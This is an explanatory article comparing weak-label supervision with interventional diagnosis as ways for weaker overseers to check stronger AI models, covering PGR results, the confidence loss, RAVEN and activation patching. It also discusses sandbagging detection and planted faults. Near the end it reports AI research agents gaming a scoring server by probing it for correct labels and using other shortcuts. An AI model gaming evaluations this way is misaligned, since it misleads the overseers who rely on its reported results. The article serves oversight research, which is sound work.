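# Weak labels or internal interventions: two ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger model

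## Two ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one

AI oversight means checking what an AI model does and correcting it. Most current methods rely on people who can tell good output from bad. Developers collect human ratings of a model's answers and train the model towards the highly rated ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this fails. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer can reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The overseer is then weaker than the system it oversees. Researchers can study this problem on a small scale by replacing the human reviewer with a less capable model.

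Suppose a small language model has to oversee a larger one on competition maths problems. The small model has no answer key and gets four in ten problems wrong, while the larger one gets two in ten wrong.

One option is for the small model to supply labels. It answers a few thousand math problems, and the larger model trains on those answers as if they were all correct. This may make the larger model worse, because it could learn to reproduce the small model's mistakes. But the larger model probably learned most of the relevant mathematics in its earlier training. If so, the labels only have to draw out, or elicit, an ability it already has, and flawed labels might be good enough for that.

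The small model can also intervene in the larger model's reasoning. Suppose the larger model writes out a solution line by line and reaches a wrong answer. The overseer goes back to line five, inserts a short remark from the small model ("try small values of n first"), and lets the larger model continue. If continuations from that point reach the right answer more often with the remark than without it, the larger model was able to solve the problem and had made a repairable mistake. *Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses weak models' short hints in this way to repair a stronger model's reasoning. Someone still has to check the final answers to tell helpful remarks from harmful ones.

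The *strong model* is the more capable model, which is being overseen. The *weak supervisor* is the less capable model, or the person, that oversees it. A *weak label* is an answer or preference from the weak supervisor that is used as a training target even though it may be wrong, and *weak-label supervision* means training a strong model on such labels. The *ground truth* is the set of correct answers, which the experimenter knows and the weak supervisor does not. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is the finding that a strong model can outperform the supervisor whose labels it was trained on, which comes from experiments that trained GPT-4 on GPT-2-level labels.

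An experimenter who holds the ground truth can put a number on how well the labels worked. Burns and colleagues call it the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (score after weak-label training − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model reaches after training on the ground truth. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model scores 70% after training on the supervisor's labels, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with ground-truth labels.

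### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The *weights* are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. To set them during training, the developer shows the network an example, measures how far off its prediction was, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *fine-tuning* as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. Weak-label supervision is fine-tuning on data with weak labels.

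*Activations* are the intermediate results, the numbers that the network computes while it works on one particular input. Two different maths problems pass through the same weights and produce different activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the relation compactly. Leaving out some of their indices, it is

*a*ₗ = *f*ₗ(*a*ₗ₋₁)

where *a*ₗ stands for the activations at layer *l* (a layer is one stage of the computation) and *f*ₗ for the arithmetic that the weights of that layer define. The input text is *a*₀, and the last layer's activations are the output.

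In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. This is convenient for an overseer because a change to the stream at one layer carries through to all the later layers, so a researcher can alter the computation partway through and see the effect on the output.

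### Three places to intervene

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model's written reasoning, activations or weights, made to see how its output changes. *Interventional diagnosis* uses interventions to find where or why a model fails.

The written reasoning is the easiest place to start. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can cut this text off, add or replace a sentence, and let the model continue. This doesn't require access to the network's internals. Because the text is in ordinary language, the overseer can be a small language model that can't interpret activation vectors.

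In *activation patching*, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, a researcher replaces activations from one run of the model with those from another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. For example, the clean input might be "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5" and the corrupted input the same sentence with 15 apples. The model should answer 7 to the first and 10 to the second. The researcher runs the corrupted sentence but, at one chosen layer and word position, overwrites the activations with those saved from the clean run. If the answer changes from 10 to 7, the activations there carry the number of apples in a form that later layers use. Repeating the swap across layers and positions maps where the information travels. Ablation is a cruder method that disables a component,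 for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs.

*Steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. To build a vector for politeness, a researcher can record activations on polite and on rude text, average each set, and subtract the rude average from the polite one. Adding this vector while the model runs should make its output more polite, subtracting it should make the output less polite, and a multiplier sets the strength of the effect.

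Both techniques become more informative when the researcher commits to a prediction first. A *causal hypothesis* states which internal part carries which variable and how that part affects the output. For example, it might state that a particular position at layer 14 holds the number of apples and that later layers subtract from it. The hypothesis also predicts which interventions should have no effect. If two problems both start with 12 apples, swapping their activations at that position should leave both answers unchanged. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes causal scrubbing, a method that relies on such swaps.

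Finally, a researcher can change the weights by setting some to zero, rewriting those that seem to store a particular fact, or fine-tuning the model briefly to see what behavior appears. Unlike a patch, which affects a single run, a change to the weights affects every run until someone undoes it.

Both approaches can change a model's weights, but for different purposes. Someone who trains on weak labels wants to keep the changed model, whereas someone who intervenes wants to learn from the change and may then discard the model. A few methods are hard to classify. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model supplies no answers or preferences, only comments on the strong model's attempts. A frozen copy of the strong model reads each comment and acts as teacher, and a trainable copy learns to match the teacher without seeing the comment. This method uses no weak labels, but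 it is closer to weak-label supervision because it produces a better model rather than a finding about the old one.

How much of this an overseer can do depends on its access to the stronger model. With *black-box access*, it can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* adds the activations and weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts a gray-box level in between, which may include the chain of thought. Papers classify fine-tuning differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under a separate "outside-the-box" heading, with training data and source code, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box or white-box access. This matters for weak labels because an overseer who uses them needs permission to train the model, even if they never look inside it.

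### Reading internals is not changing them

A great deal of work on model internals involves no intervention at all. The standard tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for the maths case, a researcher runs the strong model on a thousand problems, saves the activations at one layer, notes which problems the model got right, and fits a simple statistical model that predicts "right" or "wrong" from the saved numbers. The network stays exactly as it was. (Wang and colleagues call their hint-writing weak model a "diagnostic probe", which is a different use of the word. Their model changes the strong model's reasoning and so does intervene.)

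An overseer can also read a model's weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) investigates whether a language model can take another network's raw weights as input and answer questions about how that network behaves. This is ambitious, but it still reads the network rather than intervening on it.

A successful probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls signals that are readable but have no causal connection to the output "epiphenomenal", and from the outside they look the same as signals that affect the output. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe may also score well by memorizing which words occur, so researchers check how well the same kind of probe learns random labels. To find out whether the model relies on the information, researchers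 have to intervene by removing or altering it and checking whether the output changes.

Joshi and colleagues use the refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, the researcher may say only that refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways might also produce refusals, and it doesn't guarantee that the result will hold for a new jailbreak. Similarly, a steering vector can reliably produce refusals even if the model's ordinary computation doesn't use that vector.

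Intervening on a model's internal states gives stronger evidence than reading them, but the results still need interpretation. A patch can change behaviour by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* lists this among several pitfalls. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) warns that an effect that appears under only one kind of corruption may be a side effect of that corruption, so it applies six different interventions to the same internal states.

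### Improving a model, finding a fault, vouching for a model

People use "oversight" for at least three jobs, and a method can be good at one and useless for the others. One job is improving a model. Another is finding faults, which means describing what goes wrong, and where or why. The third is vouching for a model, which means making a statement about it that somebody else can rely on.

Each of these jobs can be done without the others. Fine-tuning can raise a maths score without revealing why it was low, and a researcher can trace an arithmetic error to one layer without changing the model. A model with one fault repaired may still have many others. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a plan for aligning systems much smarter than people, separated similar tasks. It called for a training signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and separately for automated searches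 for problematic behaviour and problematic internals. It also proposed deliberately training misaligned models to confirm that the detection techniques catch them.

That last proposal has become a common way to score diagnostic methods. A *planted behaviour* is a fault deliberately trained into a model so that the experimenter knows what a good method should find. *Pando* (2026) plants a decision rule in a model and also controls what the model reveals about it. Some of its models give a truthful rationale with each answer, some give a rationale that describes a different rule, and some give none. This variation matters because if a model will state its rule when asked, a tool for reading its internals may add nothing beyond asking.

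Vouching for a model starts with stating a claim about it, before gathering evidence. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit weighs the available evidence against a stated claim, a stated scope, and criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. "This image classifier is robust" is too vague to audit, but "this classifier keeps its required accuracy when we add this kind of noise to these test images" is specific enough. Here, to *certify* means to support a stated claim about a model to a stated degree, under stated assumptions.

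Researchers designed weak labels to improve models and interventional diagnosis to find faults, so the two methods compete little on those jobs. They do compete as ways to vouch for a model. Suppose a developer wants to assure a regulator that its model isn't *sandbagging*, which means performing worse on a test than it is able to. The developer could fine-tune the model on weak labels and see whether its score jumps. It could also disturb the activations or weights and see whether a hidden ability appears. The training test assumes that imperfect labels are enough to draw the ability out, while the internal test assumes that the disturbance would interfere with the sandbagging more than with the ability itself. If neither test finds a hidden ability, the developer has to argue that its method would have detected one if it existed.

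### What "weak" means

"Weak" refers to performance on the task, not to size. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the strong and weak models both have about four billion parameters (weights and similar learned numbers), but the weak one solves fewer of the maths problems.

A model's performance also depends on the task. Solving a problem, spotting an error in someone else's solution and stopping an agent before it does damage are different skills, and a model may rank differently on each. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares models as supervisors of AI agents in a simulated environment. A small model was as good as any supervisor tested at live oversight, and it prevented more damage than a frontier model that was among the best at explaining failures afterwards. This ranking comes from one environment and may not hold in others, but it shows that a small model is not necessarily the weaker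 one at a particular task.

Weak-label experiments include a weak supervisor by design. Burns and colleagues, for example, build a supervisor that performs worse than the strong model's ceiling and measure both. Interventional research often has no weak supervisor. The overseer may be a team of specialists with white-box access to a modest open model, or an AI agent at least as capable as its target. Such a study can show that a technique finds faults when experts use it, but not whether a weaker overseer could use it on a much more capable model.

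## GPT-2-level labels used to train GPT-4

The labelling approach began with an experiment that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI released in December 2023 and published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The strong model in their largest runs was GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, which the company has long since replaced. Later researchers still use the team's design and scoring formula.

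The supervisors were small models from an OpenAI series that shared GPT-4's general architecture and training text but took much less computation to train. "GPT-2-level" refers to how well these small models performed, not to GPT-2 itself. The largest model in the series took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

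### The three training runs

Each pairing of a supervisor with a strong model takes three training runs. One of the tasks is SciQ, a set of science questions. The team turned each question into several items, each with one proposed answer for the model to judge correct or incorrect. They then split the set of items into two halves.

In the first run, the team fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of the items with the ground truth. This model then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as 0.7 that a proposed answer is correct. In the second run, the team fine-tuned a large model on those labels. In the third, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on the ground truth, and its performance is the ceiling. The formula for the performance gap recovered uses all three models' scores on unseen test items.

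A side experiment on images shows the arithmetic. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a much better vision network called DINO. AlexNet got 56.6% of the test images right, DINO got 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, and it got 74.9% after training on the ground truth:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42

Papers usually write this as 42%. A second version of DINO was less accurate, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR, 58%, because its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%. PGR is therefore useful for judging how well the labels worked on a given strong model, but much less useful for deciding which model to use.

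### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The team first fine-tuned the strong model on the weak labels without adding anything to keep it from learning its supervisor's mistakes. The strong model outperformed its supervisor in almost every pairing, though the margin depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language benchmarks on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to two-way choices on which guessing scores 50%. Even with the weakest supervisors, the strong models recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the PGR for the largest strong models was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the strong model. The increase with strong-model size is encouraging because human overseers can expect the models they oversee to keep growing.

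On chess puzzles, where the model reads the moves of a game and has to produce the best next move, the second trend was reversed. For any given supervisor, the PGR fell as the strong model grew. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. Some strong models trained by very weak supervisors played worse than they had before any fine-tuning. The chess results improved substantially with "bootstrapping", in which the smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping did little for the language tasks and nothing for the third setting.

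The third setting, reward modelling, is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores in place of human ratings when they train the chatbot. The team used the comparison data from ChatGPT's training. In the published version, the PGR was near 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size.

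One possible reason is that a base model does not already represent which chatbot replies people prefer. To test this, the team first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad replies but not the human ratings. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. Stopping the training at the best point brought the PGR to 30–40%, but finding that point required the ground truth, which a real overseer would not have.

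### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pulls the strong model towards every label, including the wrong ones. The team's most successful remedy on the language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss, mixes the strong model's own current verdict into the training target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed answer a probability of 0.3 of being correct and the strong model gives it 0.9. Plain training would pull the strong model towards 0.3. The confidence loss first rounds the strong model's 0.9 to 1. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest models, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is much closer to the strong model's original 0.9.

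The weight α starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training, so that the strong model learns the task from the labels before its own predictions count for much. The cut-off for rounding also changes from batch to batch, so that exactly half of each batch counts as "correct". Otherwise the strong model could end up giving the same answer to everything. This adjustment works only because the team had balanced the datasets, and they consider it practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. There is no obvious way to apply it to writing code.

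For the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The strong model came close to its ceiling on many of the datasets. The loss also made the strong model copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as it was designed to do.

The gains depended on a large gap between the models. With smaller strong models, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also failed to help, or hurt performance, on datasets where larger models score lower even with ground-truth training. This fits the method, which reinforces the strong model's existing predictions whether or not they are correct.

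The open research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public models, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to label data for a Llama model with eight billion. The basic effect appeared on all 21 datasets where the models' scores allowed it to be measured. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of them, but the average gain was too small and uneven to be statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues also saw little effect from the confidence loss for models in this size range, so the two results are consistent.

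### Why a strong model can beat its supervisor

It is odd that this works, because plain fine-tuning rewards the strong model only for matching its supervisor. Burns and colleagues explain it as elicitation. A large base model probably already represents the difference between correct and incorrect science answers, and mostly correct labels are enough to train it to use that difference in its answers. The supervisor's errors come from a small network's crude rules of thumb, which the large network may not represent in a convenient form.

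EleutherAI puts the same idea in terms of prior beliefs. The labels are better evidence for "predict what the small model would say" than for "predict the truth", because the first rule fits them perfectly. But the strong model starts out much closer to predicting the truth, and limited training is not enough to move it away.

Some of the original team's measurements support this account. On a subset of the language tasks, they used ground-truth labels to train linear probes on the strong model's final activations. The probes reached 72% accuracy on the base model. After the team fine-tuned the model on weak labels, new probes trained on the ground truth reached 78%. Fully fine-tuning the model on the ground truth reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, which is hard to explain if the model was only learning to copy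 those labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) bases a theory on the same hypothesis, that weak labels make concepts from pre-training more salient and add no new ability.

The largest models could also do many of the tasks almost as well with five worked examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning. This supports the view that weak labels elicit abilities the model already has, but it also makes the main results less surprising, because those abilities were easy to bring out.

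### When the strong model learns the errors

The strong model could instead learn to predict its supervisor's labels, mistakes included. With unlimited labels and perfect fitting, plain fine-tuning should produce this outcome, giving a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues found clear signs that strong models learn their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the ground truth gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. Stopping according to the weak labels, as an overseer could, gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping according to the ground truth. The strong models also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have been repeating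 some errors. Larger strong models repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, although they have more capacity to learn patterns in the labels.

The effect of label errors depends on their kind as well as their number. The team built sets of artificial labels on SciQ, using only simple classifiers on top of one model's activations. In one set, the supervisor used a subset of the strong classifier's input features. The strong classifier could therefore reproduce all of the supervisor's judgements, and it barely improved on them. In another set, the team randomly flipped correct labels until their accuracy matched that of the first set. Random errors have no pattern to learn, and the strong classifier was much more accurate than these labels.

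Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into an exact result for a simplified case. Their strong model is a linear one, such as a linear classifier on frozen activations, and it can represent only some patterns. In the main version of the theory, the supervisor's squared error splits into a part that the strong model can represent and a part that it cannot. The strong model inherits the first and filters out the second:

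strong model's error = ceiling error + inherited error

gain over the supervisor = filtered error − ceiling error

The ceiling error is the error that remains after the strong model is trained on the ground truth. The strong model therefore beats its supervisor only if it filters out more error than its own limitations add. In one example, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the strong model ends up with an error of 3 under one and 6 under the other. The only difference is whether the strong model can represent the supervisor's large errors. No amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which case applies, but a modest number of correct labels is. These results assume linear models, and fine-tuning a whole language model breaks that assumption.

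Adding more weak labels does not reliably help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), also about linear models, identifies one regime in which the strong model beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels stays within a bounded range. In a second regime, which applies to sufficiently large strong models, extra labels help. Several methods from 2026, including *Trust Functions*, aim to select the labels worth learning from.

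### How the experiment differs from people overseeing superhuman models

Burns and colleagues list two main ways in which their set-up may be too easy. The first is that future models may imitate their supervisors more easily than GPT-4 did. Those models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because people wrote so much of their training text. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human labels might therefore easily imitate human answers and never show what it could do beyond that.

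The team simulated an extreme case by writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that copying the supervisor required no skill. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. Real overseers won't put their answers in the prompt, but the result shows how much the main findings depend on these supervisors being hard to imitate.

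The second difference is that the strong models had probably seen many of the tasks in pretraining. Science questions and their answers are common on the internet, so the base models had learned from examples of people performing at the level the experiment was trying to elicit. No one has written examples of superhuman performance for future models to learn from, and knowledge that a model has worked out for itself may be harder to elicit. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because DINO had learned from images without any labels and AlexNet's labels still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap for its two versions.

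People may also make different kinds of mistakes than small models do. A person would probably label easy cases correctly and fail on hard ones, so the team trained strong models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct answers. The models did well on the full test set, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The same restriction often hurt large models less on the language tasks.

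The team's wider plan for alignment also assumes that base models are capable but have no long-term goals, and so will not deceive their trainers. None of the experiments involved a strong model with a motive to hide what it could do.

### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

The original paper left open why gains varied so much from task to task. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the answer in how similar the two models' mistakes are. Simply counting agreements would not do, since two accurate models agree most of the time by both being right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

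similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, their agreement is 0.09 above that baseline, out of a possible 0.18, so the similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

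Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of one to three billion parameters with three strong ones of seven to nine billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the original language tasks using the confidence loss. The strong model gained more when the two models were less similar before training (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. They note that the correlation doesn't prove that dissimilarity causes the gains.

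Goel and colleagues also split the test questions according to which models could answer them. On questions the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the newly trained strong model was right 71.9% of the time. The supervisor could not have provided those answers, so this is good evidence of elicitation. On questions the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the strong model was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to complementary knowledge that the supervisor passed on. Some of the 42.2% may be ordinary variation, because two copies of a network trained on different labels will disagree on some questions anyway.

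If supervisors do pass on knowledge of their own, the usual ceiling is too low. Averaged over all runs, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the strong models trained on their labels 82.5%, and the ceiling models 86.3%, for a PGR of about 46%. A perfect combination of supervisor and ceiling model would score 89.2%, and against that ceiling the same training recovers only a third of the gap. Building such a combination would require knowing which model to believe on each question, so 89.2% is best read as an upper limit.

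More capable models make more similar mistakes, which is worrying for oversight. Goel and colleagues found this trend in a comparison of 130 language models on two benchmarks, even among models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

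These comparisons mostly involve models of similar ability, whereas weak-label supervision deliberately pairs a weaker model with a stronger one. A small supervisor may stay different enough from a frontier model to be useful. The trend is a more direct problem for plans in which each generation of models labels data for a slightly better one, as in the chess bootstrapping.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

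In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. An overseer of a more capable system will often have to judge unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated the AlexNet and DINO experiment, but this time AlexNet, which had trained on clean photographs, labelled images corrupted by noise, blur, frost and the like. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the PGR was negative, meaning that DINO did worse than the supervisor whose labels it had trained on.

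An overseer without the ground truth could not directly tell whether the strong model was right, since the model can match the overseer's labels closely and still be wrong. EleutherAI similarly concludes from its own uneven results that somebody has to verify the outcome with a signal more reliable than the weak labels.

The remedy that Jeon and colleagues propose, called RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns during training how far to rely on each. They noticed that supervisors which perform about equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data, so finding the good ones is worth the effort. With three supervisors the training target for each example is

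target = θ₁ × label 1 + θ₂ × label 2 + θ₃ × label 3

where the weights θ add up to 1. Training starts on the examples where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights. This gives the strong model a reasonable first grasp of the task. The method then moves to the full data and alternates between two adjustments. One fits the strong model to the current mixture of labels, and the other shifts the weights towards the supervisors whose labels best match the strong model's predictions. Without the warm-up, the weights could simply settle on whichever supervisor happened to resemble the strong model's poor initial guesses. In most runs the largest weight went to the supervisor that really was the most accurate, although the method never saw a correct label for the new data.

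The researchers tested RAVEN on wildlife photographs from new camera sites, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. On average, a single supervisor recovered 1.8% of the gap, simply averaging three supervisors recovered 10.4%, and RAVEN with three supervisors recovered 16.1%. On the wildlife photographs, RAVEN reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the supervisor and a ceiling of 94.8%. On the corrupted images, it brought the PGR above zero for 17 of the 19 types of corruption, but for 15 of those the PGR was only about 5% or less.

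RAVEN did better at training a chatbot on preferences. The supervisors had learned to judge which replies were more helpful and then had to judge which were less harmful. GPT-4o judged the final replies, and PGR rose from 22% with one supervisor to 59% with RAVEN. Some of the PGRs in this study should be read with care because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was very small. In one test on product reviews the gap was only 1.6 points, so a competing method that scored 3.5 points below the supervisor received a PGR of −218%.

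RAVEN depends on its supervisors making different mistakes. The theoretical argument that it finds the best supervisor assumes that the supervisors' average prediction is usually close to the best supervisor's. If most supervisors share an error, the warm-up will include it among the "easy" examples, and the weights will then favour the supervisors that make it. In the main experiments, the supervisors were copies of one model, differing mainly in their random starting points. RAVEN also outperformed competing methods on images when the supervisors differed in architecture or training data, with a PGR of around 10% in both cases. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that differences between random starting points may not capture how human annotators differ, particularly in fields that require expertise.

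## Later methods for getting more out of weak labels

People devised the confidence loss and RAVEN and tuned them by hand. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this work to AI agents. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to invent training methods that would raise the performance gap recovered as far as possible. The weak supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The agents were far more capable than either, but the weak labels still came from the smaller Qwen model.

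The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the performance gap. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment without the correct labels. It could train models, share findings and code with the other agents, and send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they reached almost three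 times the human baseline.

### How the agents' methods work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail, which have PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Most use the strong model's knowledge to estimate how reliable each weak label is.

The method that scored 0.93 uses the principle that swapping the order of two replies shouldn't change which one a model prefers. It runs the strong model on every pair in both orders, saves the activations, and fits a probe whose outputs are consistent across the two orders. This step needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "better", so the method uses the orientation that matches most of the weak labels.

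The method then builds a training set. It favours examples on which the probe and the weak label agree, and it nearly always leaves out those on which they disagree, since one of the two must be wrong. After one pass of fine-tuning on this set, it stops using labels altogether. It makes small random changes to the weights and scores each change on 200 unlabelled examples:

score = (1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) × |2*p* − 1|

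Here *p* is the model's probability that A is better when A comes first, and *p*′ is its probability that B is better when B comes first. The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. If *p* is 0.9 and *p*′ is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that favours whichever reply comes first might have 0.9 for both and score only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The method adjusts the weights to raise the score. It repeats this from 16 random starting points and averages the results, leaving out the extremes.

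The weak labels only orient the probe and guide one pass of training. The rest depends on the strong model already ranking replies consistently. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model that always preferred the longer reply would also score well.

Another method, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It first asks the untrained strong model for its opinion of each pair, using several prompts and both orders. It then looks for the supervisor error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the strong model's opinions and how much these vary. Finally, it combines the two sources with Bayes' rule:

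P(A is better, given the weak label) ∝ P(weak label, if A is better) × P(A is better)

Suppose the strong model gives a probability of 0.8 that A is better, but the weak label favours B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor favours B 70% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The new probability for A is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63. If the supervisor chose at random, the probability would stay at 0.8. The strong model trains on these corrected labels, and the method then repeats the correction using the model's new predictions.

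The other three methods mainly change which labels count and when. "Overlap density" (0.75) keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels fit best with the strong model's internal representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. "Epiplexity" (0.62) softens the labels of examples that the strong model makes little progress on during training. The simplest method (0.68) first trains on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. One of the hand-tuned baselines also trained on confident labels but scored no higher than 0.23, so much of the improvement may come from details the agents found by trying many versions.

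### Other tasks, a larger model and cheating

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a harder test by applying two of the methods to new tasks, judging solutions to maths and coding problems. They allowed themselves to adjust only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much poorer on code than on maths.

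The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. According to the technical post, they tested the Bayes' rule method, which had scored 0.78, although Anthropic describes the trial as a test of the most effective method. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the methods that scored higher. Wen and colleagues blame the way they asked the model for its opinion. They made it choose between A and B without reasoning first, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

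The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs against their own tests and read off the results. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their prediction on a single example, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR had gone up. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

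The search worked because the server held the ground truth, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human ability. A developer could run the same search on tasks people can grade and hope the winning method carries over to the harder ones, but the Sonnet 4 trial is a reason for caution.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" research tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria. They argue that on fuzzy tasks that people judge poorly, optimizing for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

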